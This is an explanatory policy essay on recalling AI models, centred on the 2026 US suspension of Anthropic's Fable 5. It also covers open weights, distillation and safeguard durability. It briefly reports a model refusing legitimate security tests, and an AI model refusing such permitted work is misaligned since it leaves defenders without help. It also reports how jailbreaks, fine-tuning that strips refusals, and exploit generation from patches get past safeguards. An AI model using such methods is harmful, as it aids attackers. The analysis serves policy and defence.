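The loss of Fable 5 was easier to handle because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Notion, which makes software for notes and project work, disabled Fable 5 in its product and switched automated agents from that model to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records a "minor" incident that lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

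Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes tools for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension.

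That claim is hard to accept in full, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Legion's competitors had lost it too. A company that had moved its entire product to the new model in that time would have faced disruption, but it could have gone back to the model it was using earlier that week. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost 15 months when OpenAI first removed it. Withdrawal is probably least disruptive soon after release, before people have organised their work or lives around a model.

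Some customers may not have known that they were using Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies' software might switch to the newest model automatically or use it through another supplier. The firm advised companies to find every way their software used the model, and to check that a substitute was suitable before sending work to it. For example, a hospital that had approved Fable 5 for summarising patients' notes might not have approved Opus 4.8.

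The withdrawal also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. The digital rights group EFF objected that the order also kept defenders from using the best tools available.

### Whether the withdrawal reduced the danger

The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

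If this is right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to stop an attacker, who could have got the same help from the model recommended in the error notice. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government's letter gave no details to support this.

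The pause could have been reasonable even if the alarm was false. A government can lift a suspension but cannot undo an attack on a power station, so it makes sense to suspend a model on less evidence than a permanent ban would require. But officials could have made a quick, useful check on the afternoon of 12 June by giving the Amazon researchers' prompts to two or three other public models. Anthropic stated that evening that such models could find the same flaws.

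Anthropic used the 19 days to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic probably could have made this correction without taking the model offline, since in August it improved its biology classifier while the public kept using Fable 5.

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow fault, but the withdrawal was closer to a rollback than a recall. Customers had no copies to return, and Anthropic moved them to an earlier model on servers that it or its partners controlled. The withdrawal did not contain the capability, because other models already had it. It also could not reverse any harm, although Anthropic knew of no case in which someone had caused harm by bypassing the safeguards.

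The episode may make developers and their partners less willing to report faults. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and the product was offline within days. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus suggests that Anthropic brought this on itself by describing its models as dangerous, because "eventually a government takes you at your word". A company that drew this lesson could say less about what its models can do. By contrast, people on the shuttle programme filed thousands of discrepancy reports, and NASA could fix or waive a fault without grounding the fleet each time.

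### Using export law to withdraw a model

For the first time, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a single company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Using a hosted model probably does not count as an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The department could reply that a foreign company might train a copy on enough of those answers. The essay counters that export rules already exempt compiled software from this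 provision, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal position at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. The letter did not include that argument. According to Gizmodo, it cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

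Export law was also poorly suited to the danger because it restricts access based on who is using a model, while the government was worried about what the model would do for anyone who tricked it. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign criminal. The order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. If it could have, Fable 5 would have stayed online in the United States with its supposed flaw intact.

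Nationality also affected who regained access to the models first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Tech Policy Press notes that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Foreign partners in the defensive programme waited longer. In the letter that ended the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed commitments from Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

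Both Anthropic and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to replace this improvised method with a proper process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Because such a process would take longer than an afternoon, Congress would also need to allow a short emergency suspension and decide how soon the government must produce its evidence.

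### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request milder measures, such as new safeguards, and can make a provider's promises binding. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

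The Act defines withdrawal and recall separately, but only for AI systems (products built on models), not for the models themselves. Withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the organisations using it or disabling it there. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company could withdraw a hosted model from Europe within hours, though it could remain on sale everywhere else.

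A recall is less certain to succeed, and the Act allows for this by defining a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system. A company that had published a model's weights might meet that definition by deleting its own posting and asking everyone to erase their copies, even if nobody erased them.

### What OpenAI's incident plan leaves open

A developer usually learns about a fault before a government does, so its plans matter more in the first few hours. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework on 28 May to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

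OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how serious it is and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then look for the cause and, if necessary, act to "mitigate and contain" the incident. Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and reports the incident to the authorities if the law requires it.

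Rolling back a model could be a way to contain an incident, but the published procedure doesn't mention it. The procedure also doesn't specify what level of harm would lead OpenAI to withdraw a model, who would decide, or any deadline. OpenAI has a more detailed internal response plan that may cover these things, but users and regulators can't hold the company to rules they haven't seen.

OpenAI is clearer about what happens before release. If a model's remaining risk is too high, the company will not deploy it without further safeguards. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Those conditions would make good triggers for withdrawal. For instance, if OpenAI had accepted a model's hacking ability because nobody could get past its safeguards, it would have to reconsider once someone found a reliable way to do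 so. But its framework does not commit it to taking the model offline while it reconsiders.

This gap matters most for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but it means the company expects to find some of the harm after people have the model, so it should say in advance how it would respond. The sycophancy of April 2025 would probably have fallen below the framework's threshold for severe harm, so OpenAI's later promise to block launches over bad behaviour may be more relevant if something similar happens again.

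After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not propose a score at which it would switch a model off.

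## How models and their capabilities spread beyond recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because only Anthropic and its partners held the weights. It had no such control over the abilities that had worried the government. Other companies can acquire a capability without the first developer's consent, either by training on its model's answers or by developing the capability independently. A developer can also choose to publish the weights, which is the hardest route to reverse.

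### Why nobody can recall a download

A model's weights are ordinary computer data, and any copy works as well as the original. A phone maker can correct a fault in millions of phones overnight because the phones contact its servers. Downloaded weights don't contact the developer, so people get a correction only if they choose to download a newer version, and someone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

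Asking people to delete their copies would not help much. In the invented hospital case, some 6,000 people downloaded version 4. If 99.9% of them deleted it on request, about six copies would survive, and any of their owners could put the model back online.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned about this permanence but also counted it as a benefit. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models give users "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". OpenAI's users lacked such a base when the company removed GPT-4o, and some protested.

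The size of the largest models partly limits misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large hard drive, but running the model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand for the previous version, Kimi K3, overwhelmed its computers within three days, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*.

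A government could therefore ask cloud companies not to run a dangerous open model, which would stop many people who cannot afford the hardware to run it themselves. This would only work for a while, because models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and by March 2026 their lead exceeded 400 million downloads. An American law against publishing weights would not apply to the Chinese developers whose models lead in downloads.

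Download counts are a crude measure of use. An automated system may download the same model repeatedly, which is one reason to remove duplicates, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) did using Hugging Face's internal records. But a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and copies passed between people never appear in the count. The exact number matters little for recall, because a model can spread again from a single surviving copy.

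Lambert and Brand also looked at derived models, which people make by training a downloaded model further, for example to improve its answers in another language. If the original developer later corrects a flaw, the correction does not reach these models. Each model's maintainer has to make the correction again or start over from the new version.

A model's original developer may be in a different country from the businesses that use it. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. An American business could rely on a Chinese model without knowing it, and might never hear about a fault in it.

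### How far open models are behind

If the best open model is six months behind the best hosted one, withdrawing a hosted model two months after its release keeps its abilities out of public use for about four months, until open models match them. Estimates of the gap between open and hosted models vary with what researchers test.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a much longer lag on private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It estimated that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

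AISI looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated company network, the model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusted the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models appeared to be catching up.

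| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Open models had not matched it by July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

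An average can also hide the ability that matters. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with one American model in 93 days on one index, but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another. A hospital can't learn from either figure whether the model can break into its records. The gap in the particular dangerous ability is much more useful than the overall gap for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

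### Safeguards that wear off

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the published weights retain this training. It would be a good substitute for recall if it lasted. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it survives deliberate changes to the model.

Researchers tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open models, searching for the settings that made each model most likely to help with harmful requests. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to harmful requests but can no longer carry them out poses little threat. On a scale where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means full and convincing help, every model scored above 0.74 after its most harmful alteration, including five versions that had been hardened against tampering.

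These were small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues also tested some with up to 70 billion. The results are strong evidence that current defences fail, but they do not directly cover models with trillions of parameters. The tests also measure whether a model complies with requests more than its ability to cause harm.

Earlier studies often reported defences that survived thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When outside testers examined such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which reviews 15 defences, points out that whoever holds the weights decides how long to continue training, a problem that better testing cannot solve. A defence that lasts 100 steps will therefore stop very few people who can run 1,000.

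Some open models will carry out harmful tasks with little or no tampering. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied if the testers asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.AI had helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models, but it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

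A developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. If a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, removing its refusals will not teach it how. This approach looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it break into software. Someone with the weights could still try to teach the model the missing material, but would first have to know it or find it.

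### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model using only the answers of a "teacher" model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records to see how common this has become. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train an open model from Alibaba.

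The researchers paid for each answer once and could then reuse it. They would still have had all 10,750 examples even if OpenAI had withdrawn o1 the next day.

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory (2026), they allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional bans. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but described it as the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

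The advisory lists which American models each company used, and it includes GPT-5 among those that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for a later update, though the advisory does not mention one. The discrepancy does not undermine the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the specifics.

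The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, 38 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and the June withdrawal had kept Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. If the allegation is right, Moonshot got the data it wanted with less than three weeks of access, and Anthropic's classifiers for blocking distillation must have missed a good deal of the extraction.

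Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks with the US Commerce Department, according to an American official who knew about the exchange. They called it a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Their defence is partly fair, because distillation is common elsewhere and not in itself illegal, but it does not address the complaint about evading access restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

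It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without, but no company has published such a comparison.

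The second view seems more plausible, since a student model cannot do everything its teacher can, and thousands of good answers are little use to a company that cannot train a strong model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altering answers could slow distillation, but it needs very accurate detection. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests might be mistaken for a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers had become worse.

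### Reaching the same capability independently

Even if a developer could protect its model's weights and answers, other teams would eventually build an equally capable model. Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to do so. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of this reduction in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability.

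They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on the computation used to train it, F, and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much extra computation helps. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.168 using three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

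At that rate, the computing requirement falls to about one thirty-sixth in two years. A training run that needs $72 million of computing today would need $12 million next year and $2 million the year after, even if chips got no cheaper. A well-funded start-up could then afford a project that only a large company can afford today.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is hard to measure. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20. In the example, the cost after two years would be $4.5 million at the lower rate and $180,000 at the higher one. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally quickly for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

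Older evidence supports the direction of this trend more than its rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or only about 1.7-fold a year. But hardware improved roughly 11-fold over the same period, and the two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet became almost 500 times cheaper.

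These figures leave out the cost of finding the better methods, and companies may keep those methods secret. But the figures do suggest that withdrawing a hosted model delays the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it permanently. The delay can still be useful. If software maintainers need three months to repair the flaws a model can find, a six-month delay is enough, provided they know about the flaws and start repairs promptly.

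### How attackers use open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The NCSC, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attributed the rise to attackers combining software that automates hacking with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

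This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it does not show how many attacks depend on them. The NCSC did not separate the attacks that used open models from those that used resellers. If every open model disappeared, some attackers would presumably switch to stolen access, which hosting companies can at least cut off when they find it.

The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That can still do a lot of damage, because attackers may now take minutes to find a forgotten password that nobody would have noticed for years.

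When programmers repair a security flaw in an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, they may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the correction can work out what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3 could turn such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can shorten the delay before an update, but nobody can take GLM 5.3 away from the people who have it.

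### The case for publishing weights

Open release lets many more people look for faults. Outsiders who use a hosted model see only its answers, and the company can end their access. Hossain and colleagues could stress-test 21 models because they had the weights, and they needed nobody's permission to publish unflattering results. AISI's researchers also use open models for some safety work that they could not do otherwise.

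Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the incident involving OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Defenders may also need a model that will discuss attacks freely. Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that the testers could not finish, and a security team doing similar work could have the same trouble.

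Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The NCSC's David Chismon also expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. Both points are persuasive about poorly defended organisations, which can't benefit from a defensive tool they have no staff to run.

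Concentration of power is another strong argument for open release. If a handful of companies hold all the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government that controls the companies can make those decisions for them. On 12 June 2026, customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 because of a single letter from the US Commerce Department. With open weights, a university or a small country could have kept running the model. Open release doesn't remove this concentration entirely, because the largest models still need computers that few organisations own, but it lets customers choose who runs them.

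Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he considered dystopian. OpenAI has an interest in the question because it sells access to closed models, and Moonshot has an opposing interest.

Perhaps the best argument for open release is that its risks depend on what people can already get. If criminals already have an open model that writes convincing scam emails, publishing another of the same quality hardly helps them. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it objected to suspending Fable 5 for something weaker models could also do. By this standard, many open releases add very little danger and bring benefits.

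The argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of capability. A hosted model with equal skill but strong safeguards is also a poor reason to publish an unguarded one, because the hosted model does not give attackers the same help. Small contributions add up too. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more effective than they were before it, they end up 63% more effective, even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor.

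### Staging before a step that nobody can undo

Moonshot has staged its open releases by offering the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it allowed 12 days between the two steps, from 23 October to 4 November.

The first of these stages gave outsiders time to produce useful evidence. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. If K3 had matched the best American models at hacking, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. But Moonshot had already announced the release date, and a company under pressure to keep its promise may be reluctant to change its plans.

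A hosted stage is good for measuring what a model can do and finding common faults, because the developer can see how people use it. It is much worse at revealing deliberate misuse, because someone planning a crime has good reason to wait ten days for a copy that nobody monitors. The stage also lets rivals start collecting the model's answers for distillation, and it works only if the developer keeps the weights secret, which Stability AI failed to do with Stable Diffusion.

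The developer therefore has to imitate that person before publishing, by having its testers remove the safeguards and measure what the altered model will do. Since almost no current safeguard survives determined tampering, the decision to publish should depend mainly on those results. Weeks of good behaviour by the hosted version don't show how the altered model will behave, because the hosted version runs with monitoring and classifiers that the altered model lacks.

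If the altered model is dangerous, a longer hosted stage can still help by giving defenders time to prepare. Ten or twelve days is rather short for this, because Anthropic's partners needed two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw. A developer whose model is well ahead of other open models has the most reason to wait, because its release would give attackers something new. Once another company has published an equally capable model, waiting protects people much less.

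There may be no outside body able to require a delay. The White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, and an American framework would have limited influence over Moonshot anyway. So the hosted stage is useful only if the developer is willing to cancel the last step, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that publishes weights has to make that decision while the model is still on its own servers, even if the hosted version has been popular.
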